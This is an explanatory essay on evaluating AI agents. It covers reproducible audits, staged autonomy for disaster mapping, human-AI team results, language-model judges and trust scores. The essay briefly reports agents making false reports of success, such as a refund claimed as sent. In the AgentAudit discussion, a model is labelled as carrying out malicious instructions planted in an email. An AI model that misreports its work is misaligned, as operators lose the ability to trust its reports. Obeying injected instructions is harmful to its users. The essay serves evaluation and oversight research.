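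| Software versions and random seeds | The same code gives a different forecast |
| Analyses the agent tried and dropped | Nobody can tell whether it searched for a convenient result |

With the first four, an auditor can rerun the analysis and should get $32,000. If they don't, the record is missing something. But a matching result shows only that the analysis is repeatable, because the saved query will double-count the order every time. To find the error, the auditor needs to calculate the figure another way, such as by adding up the original orders table.

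Rerunning the agent from scratch on the original question is also useful. If the agent now reports $22,000, the auditor can compare the two queries. If it gives a different answer on each of ten runs, the question may be too vague. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests agents on such questions, where an agent can produce a valid analysis of the wrong thing unless it first asks what the user meant. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data, and reporting the spread of results rather than a single result.

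### Correcting the number and the decision

An analyst can usually correct a query and run it again in minutes, whereas a crashed drone may be beyond repair. Each analysis by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If the agent only reads the data, its mistakes don't change the data.

The decision based on the result may be much harder to reverse. If the firm has already paid the bonus, it can ask staff to return the money, but some will have spent it and the request will annoy them all. The firm should therefore check the total before paying, even if the report has been circulating for a week. It should also record which reports and decisions used the figure, because otherwise it may correct the spreadsheet and leave the wrong number in next year's budget.

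### Earning autonomy on past emergencies

After an earthquake or flood, analysts use satellite images to map the damage, and rescue teams rely on the maps. If a map is wrong, a team can lose hours in the wrong place, and correcting the map later won't recover that time. In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that agents should do more of this work alone only as they prove reliable.

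A review of 12 benchmarks for agents that analyse satellite images and maps found that only one repeated its runs, three included unsolvable questions, and none measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy. Questions can be unsolvable for simple reasons, such as clouds hiding a flooded area. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the most solvable questions but correctly rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%.

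Repeated runs matter because an emergency service needs the agent to be right every time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs drawn from them all succeed is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%.

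An agent would have to pass each stage of testing before moving to the next:

| Stage | What happens | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The agent does set tasks repeatedly, some of them impossible | Repeated success, refusals, confidence, cost |
| Replay | It gets the request and images from a past emergency | Agreement with the map that analysts delivered |
| Shadow | It works on a live emergency, but nobody releases its maps | Agreement with analysts, time it would save them |
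| Supervised | Its maps go through normal quality control | Maps rejected, effort needed to correct them |
| Conditional | It does low-risk jobs alone, such as finding clouds | Any decline in performance |

Replay, the most distinctive stage, tests an agent on a real past disaster without endangering anyone. Emergency services can do this because they keep dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps they delivered. They can also check the agent's evidence by rerunning the steps it cites and counting how many of its claims they can reproduce.

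Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images and drafting maps for an analyst to edit. Many of the results they reviewed come from older models, so newer agents may do better, but higher scores on the same benchmarks wouldn't replace the missing tests. The replay stage also has weaknesses, because analysts made the archived maps under pressure and the maps may contain errors, and a model may have seen a famous disaster in its training data.

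The supervised stage has a more serious problem. An agent passes it if quality control rejects few of its maps, but a low rejection rate doesn't show that anyone checked them carefully. Emergency services could test how carefully the quality control analysts check by planting known errors in some of the replayed maps and asking them to review those maps.

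## How human measures compare with automated scores

Few papers on evaluating agents measure both how well an agent works and how well people work with it. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 such papers. Of these, 83% included technical metrics such as accuracy or speed, 30% included human-centred ones such as trust or usability, and 15% included both.

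They searched arXiv and Google Scholar for work published between January 2023 and April 2025. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers, agreeing on 85% of them, and a third settled the disagreements. The reviewers then asked three yes-or-no questions per category about each of the 84 papers that qualified, and put a paper in a category if at least one of that category's answers was yes.

The 30% figure probably overstates how often researchers study real users, because the rule for counting a paper as human-centred was lenient. A paper counted even if a language model had estimated how satisfied a user would be, although the reviewers flagged these cases. A satisfaction survey was also enough, though it can't show whether people catch an agent's errors.

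The exact shares may also be unreliable. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report that 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers included human-centred metrics, but the overall share, given as 30%, can't be lower than the share in both groups. Some of these percentages must be wrong or have different denominators. Still, technical metrics are far more common in every version of the figures.

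### How the two can rank agents differently

Suppose a firm is choosing between two agents. Agent A is right 90% of the time, and the firm's reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 3% of its results are uncaught errors. Agent B is right 94% of the time, but reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, so 4.2% of its results are uncaught errors. Reviewers might catch more of A's errors because A tends to leave a field blank when it fails, while B fills in a plausible number. B would score higher on a benchmark, but the firm would have more uncaught errors if it chose B.

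Errors that get through are only part of the cost. Reviewers also take time, and they reject some work that was right. Suppose a review costs $3 for each of A's results and $1 for each of B's, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of A's right results and 5% of B's. Redoing a rejected result costs $20, and an error that gets through costs $500:

| Per 1,000 results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 100 | 60 |
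| Wrong results that reviewers catch | 70 | 18 |
| Wrong results that get through | 30 | 42 |
| Right results that reviewers reject | 90 | 47 |
| Cost of reviewing | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of redoing rejected results | $3,200 | $1,300 |
| Cost of errors that get through | $15,000 | $21,000 |
| Total | $21,200 | $23,300 |

A is cheaper here, but B becomes the better choice if an error that gets through costs less than $325, because B's errors then cost less than the extra reviewing and redoing that A needs. To work this out, the firm needs the accuracy scores, the reviewers' catch rates and the costs.

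### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each question, the agent searched the record, chose one of four verdicts (yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous), and stated how confident it was.

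A simple rule then decided what a clinician would check. Verdicts above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to review. If *c* is the share accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if *R* was at least 76% with 95% confidence.

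GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost identical accuracy when working alone (72.8% and 72.5%). But GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases to pass, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the ability to rank right verdicts above wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12).

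Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical of systems with equal accuracy. The amount of review at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed far more review (61.9% against 33.9%) because its available thresholds were too far apart to meet the target without overshooting it. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and it could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed everything.

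No clinician took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, whichever system had produced them. That figure may be too high, because the agent sends people the cases it found hard, and they may find them hard too. A clinician who sees the agent's verdict might also simply agree with it.

The automated test gives a minimum accuracy for human reviewers, which a hospital can check by testing its own clinicians. Sonnet 5's arrangement still passes if clinicians get 68% of the reviewed cases right, while GPT-5.4's needs 81%. If a hospital found that its clinicians got 75% right, it could use Sonnet 5's arrangement but not GPT-5.4's.

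### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers often reduce an agent's accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

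When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required choosing between options. They did significantly better on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis describes, show how little the AI's own score can reveal:

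| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI scored 73% both at identifying birds and at spotting fake reviews, but people working with it were 21 percentage points more accurate on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled experiments weren't designed to test it.

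#### Later tests

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

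Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding people improves on what the AI scores alone, which a company needs to know before it pays for reviewers.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages and had a different AI model check more. They describe their own checks as small, so errors in individual figures are likely. The overall pattern is more believable than any single figure because it matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

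The losses may also come partly from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Researchers told participants whether their answers were right in only ten of the papers, and without that feedback people have little chance to learn when to overrule the AI.

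When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback on the outcome, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the pair seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Operators of real agents seldom get feedback on silent errors, so the result without feedback may be closer to their situation.

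These results don't prove that a firm should remove its reviewers once an agent outperforms them. The analyses average over all errors, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they stop one disastrous payment. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which resembles approving a single proposal more than supervising an agent through hours of work.

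### Finished tasks and high-quality documents

An agent can complete a task and still be hard to work with. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Each person tried two of three tasks for 20 minutes each, thinking aloud. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

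People mostly finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. But they ran into five kinds of problem:

- They misjudged what the agent could do.
- The agent expected them to trust it before it had earned their trust.
- It didn't adapt to how they wanted to work with it.
- It gave them too much to read.
- It was poor at recognising its own limits.

A completion score would record none of these problems. A satisfaction score might have missed some of them too, because participants were generally impressed even when they couldn't finish. Shome and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed errors, so the study is evidence about usability rather than about whether people can supervise agents safely. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, and newer agents may have fixed some of the problems.

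High-quality output doesn't necessarily bring high trust. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied an agent that writes software architecture documents, which describe how the parts of a system fit together and why. A language model scored 13 of the agent's documents against a list of criteria. They averaged 89%, with 100% for completeness and 93% for consistency, while 19 older documents written by people averaged 58%.

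Thirteen practitioners then used the agent for half an hour and gave interviews. Most described their trust in its diagrams as medium or a little above, and none trusted it unconditionally. Eleven said it would be unacceptable to use a document nobody had reviewed. Writing a first draft took minutes instead of days, but checking it was hard work. One participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a document would take at least a day.

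The practitioners had good reason to be cautious. Nine of them found or suspected at least one specific error, and one document described the wrong component entirely. The four who found nothing knew little about the feature and had too little time to review the document properly. The criteria covered whether a document was complete, consistent and traceable to its requirements, but not whether the design it described was sound. A document about the wrong component could still be well structured.

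The gap between quality and trust is less clear than it looks because the language model and the practitioners judged different documents. The model scored drafts that the agent wrote from unusually complete background material. It did not score the drafts that the practitioners judged, which may have been worse. The scoring model also came from the same family as the models that wrote the documents, and the documents were labelled as AI-generated. A fairer comparison would have the practitioners and the model judge the same drafts, some with planted errors.

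### Automated stand-ins for people

Human tests are slow, so developers often use a program to stand in for the people. Each kind of stand-in can predict something useful, but leaves out something that operators do:

| Stand-in | What it can predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Whether the agent can handle a typical conversation | Whether a real person would notice a mistake |
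| Language-model judge | How the work scores against written criteria | Whether an operator would reach the same verdict |
| Composite trust score | How the agent does on a chosen set of tests | Whether operators trust it, and whether they are right to |
| Guessing rate | How often the agent gives a wrong answer instead of declining | Whether operators notice wrong answers or heed a warning |

None of the studies below compared its stand-in with operators reviewing the same work.

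#### Simulated users

The simulated customers in the tau2-bench tests ask for refunds and answer the agent's questions. They are a sensible way to test thousands of conversations. But they only play the customer's role, so they can't show whether a shop manager would recognize a false report that a refund had been sent.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes a program that watches an agent's logs for unusual changes, including "trust shocks", which are bursts of negative feedback from users. To simulate a loss of trust, Shukla inserted these bursts into artificial logs, and the program detected them sooner than simpler methods did. This could help a company notice that its users are unhappy, but it would not reveal over-reliance, because people who wrongly trust an agent have no reason to complain.

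Developers could also simulate the reviewer, and check the simulation by giving it and a group of operators the same planted errors. They would need to compare which errors each caught, as well as the overall catch rates. If both caught 60% but the simulation caught the incorrect dates and the operators caught the missing refunds, the simulation would be a poor guide to which errors operators miss.

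#### Language-model judges

Klatt and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges agreed with human raters about as often as human raters agreed with each other. That makes the judges a reasonable substitute for a person who scores work against a list of criteria. They are less reliable at finding hidden errors. The best judge Advani tested did only modestly better than chance at identifying false reports of success.

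Even a perfect automated judge wouldn't predict what human reviewers do. If the judge correctly marks 60 of 1,000 results as wrong, the firm knows how many errors the agent made, but not how many its reviewers would miss. An accurate judge is more useful for building a test of those reviewers, because it can help find realistic errors to plant.

#### A composite trust score

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Composite Trust Score" for agents, from 0 to 100. It combines ten scores, each weighted between 6% and 15%, for things such as planning, choice of tools, resistance to attacks, and whether the final answer matches what the tools returned. If the score for security, faithfulness to the tools or consistent execution falls below 30, the total can't exceed 30, however high the other scores are.

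That cap is a good idea, but the results are limited. Five models each attempted nine tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6. Almost all of that gap comes from two tasks on which GPT-5 scored exactly 30. On the other seven, the two models' averages were within a point of each other. Repeating those two runs could change the result a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own.

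The composite can also hide a serious problem despite the cap. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on a task in which an email contained malicious instructions, yet the same evaluation labelled its behaviour "unsafe compliance", meaning that it understood the instructions and carried them out. Either the score or the label is misleading. Both top models got the same label for planning a trip, a task that contained no attack, so the labels may be wrong. An operator who saw only the 91 would have no reason to investigate.

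Despite its name, the score measures trustworthiness rather than trust. Nag and colleagues say they still need to calibrate its weights against evidence. They could do this by testing whether agents with higher scores cause fewer undetected errors when people supervise them.

#### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model's guessing rate is the number of questions it gets wrong divided by the number it gets wrong plus the number where it says it doesn't know. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and says it doesn't know on the other 100, its guessing rate is 100/200, or 50%.

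Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the guessing rate is the share it gets wrong rather than declines. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, but an operator can deal with "I don't know" much more easily than with a confident mistake. The guessing rate doesn't show how many mistakes a model makes, however. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 100, while a second answers 600 correctly, gets 80 wrong and declines 320. The second model's guessing rate is only 20%, compared with 50% for the first. It makes 20 fewer mistakes but leaves people with 220 more questions to answer.

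The rate also doesn't measure how operators respond to a warning. If an agent declines a third of its tasks, operators may start pressing it for an answer. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same agent, letting it decline in one group and forcing it to answer in the other, and counting the wrong answers each group accepts.

### The case for relying on automated scores

Automated scores are easy to produce in large numbers. Chatrath and colleagues scored 12,000 runs, which would have taken people 1,000 hours to review at five minutes each. Most experiments with operators are much smaller, and several had a dozen participants or fewer, so their results often can't distinguish a useful interface from a useless one. A company may find a precise measurement of the agent more useful than an imprecise measurement of its reviewers.

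Automated scores are also easier to repeat and compare. A developer can run the same tasks on two models in the same week, and can rescore the saved runs if it finds a mistake in the marking. Studies of people are harder to repeat because operators differ from each other, learn from one test to the next, and can be surprised by a given failure only once. These studies also take so long that the agent is often out of date by the time the results appear, so a company deciding whether to adopt a newly released model may have only automated scores to go on.

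The best argument is that better agents leave fewer errors to catch. An agent that is right at least 97% of the time lets errors through in no more than 3% of cases, which would match Agent A even without review. The pooled experiments also support this argument, since people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than they were.

When an agent becomes more accurate, its remaining errors may be harder to catch. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and reviewers used to catch 70% of the errors. Fewer errors will get through only if reviewers still catch more than 40%. They could catch less than that, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and a more capable model may make subtler ones. Improving accuracy would still have been worthwhile, but the benefit would be smaller than the score suggests. Testing this would require comparing how many errors similar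 reviewers catch with an old agent and a new one.

Rabanser and colleagues found that higher accuracy hasn't made agents much more reliable. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of similar tests, reports that reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks but hardly at all on open-ended ones, where operators most need to know when to check.

Some people also object that human measures are too subjective. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reply that people's experience determines whether they adopt a system, and that established questionnaires can measure that experience. This is a fair defence for predicting adoption, but people can happily adopt an agent whose errors they miss. A stronger reply is that many human measures aren't subjective. If a researcher plants 20 errors and a reviewer finds 14, the result is a count, like an accuracy score.

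The cost of human tests is a more serious objection. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of measures and adding more before full deployment. For a tool that suggests slide titles, automated scores are probably enough. For an agent that makes payments, a firm could reserve human tests for major changes to the agent or the interface and use automated scores in between.

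### Reporting the measures separately

A single combined score can hide a failure on human factors. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a weighted total of technical performance (30%), human factors (25%), stability over time (20%) and fit with the setting (25%), each scored from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 0 on human factors and 1 on the other three would get 0.75, the same total as an agent that scores 0.75 on all four. A buyer who saw only the total couldn't tell that nobody can supervise the first agent.

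Chatrath and colleagues offer a better starting point, which they call a deployment profile. It states the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together, the amount of review, the cost and the assumptions behind them. A fuller report would add what people did when they worked with the agent. For the two agents in the example, it might look like this, with invented trust ratings:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Details to report with it |
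|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90% | 94% | Number of tasks, and how results vary between runs |
| Wrong results that reviewers catch | 70% | 30% | Number of wrong results; who the reviewers were |
| Right results that reviewers reject | 10% | 5% | Number of right results |
| Cost of review per result | $3 | $1 | Time per review |
| Errors that get through | 3% | 4.2% | Whether errors were as rare in the test as in normal use |
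| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.4 | Which questionnaire, and when people answered it |
| Failures traced to the right step | Not tested | Not tested | Who searched the trace, and for how long |
| Harmful effects reversed in time | Not tested | Not tested | Which effects, and the deadline |

With the measures side by side, a buyer can see that people trust B more even though more of its errors get through. The buyer can also see which results are empty, and so knows not to assume that a good score elsewhere covers them.

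The details in the last column can change the conclusion. If reviewers saw only 20 wrong results from each agent, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88% for A and from 12% to 54% for B. Because those ranges overlap, the firm should test more errors before choosing A on this basis. An assumed number, such as the 90% success rate for clinicians, should also be labeled as an assumption so that readers don't take it for a measurement.

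Each row should give the version of the agent it describes. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends making reliability a separate goal of evaluation alongside accuracy. A company can rerun the automated tests of reliability and accuracy whenever the developer releases a new model. The rows about reviewers should keep the old version number until someone repeats the test with people.
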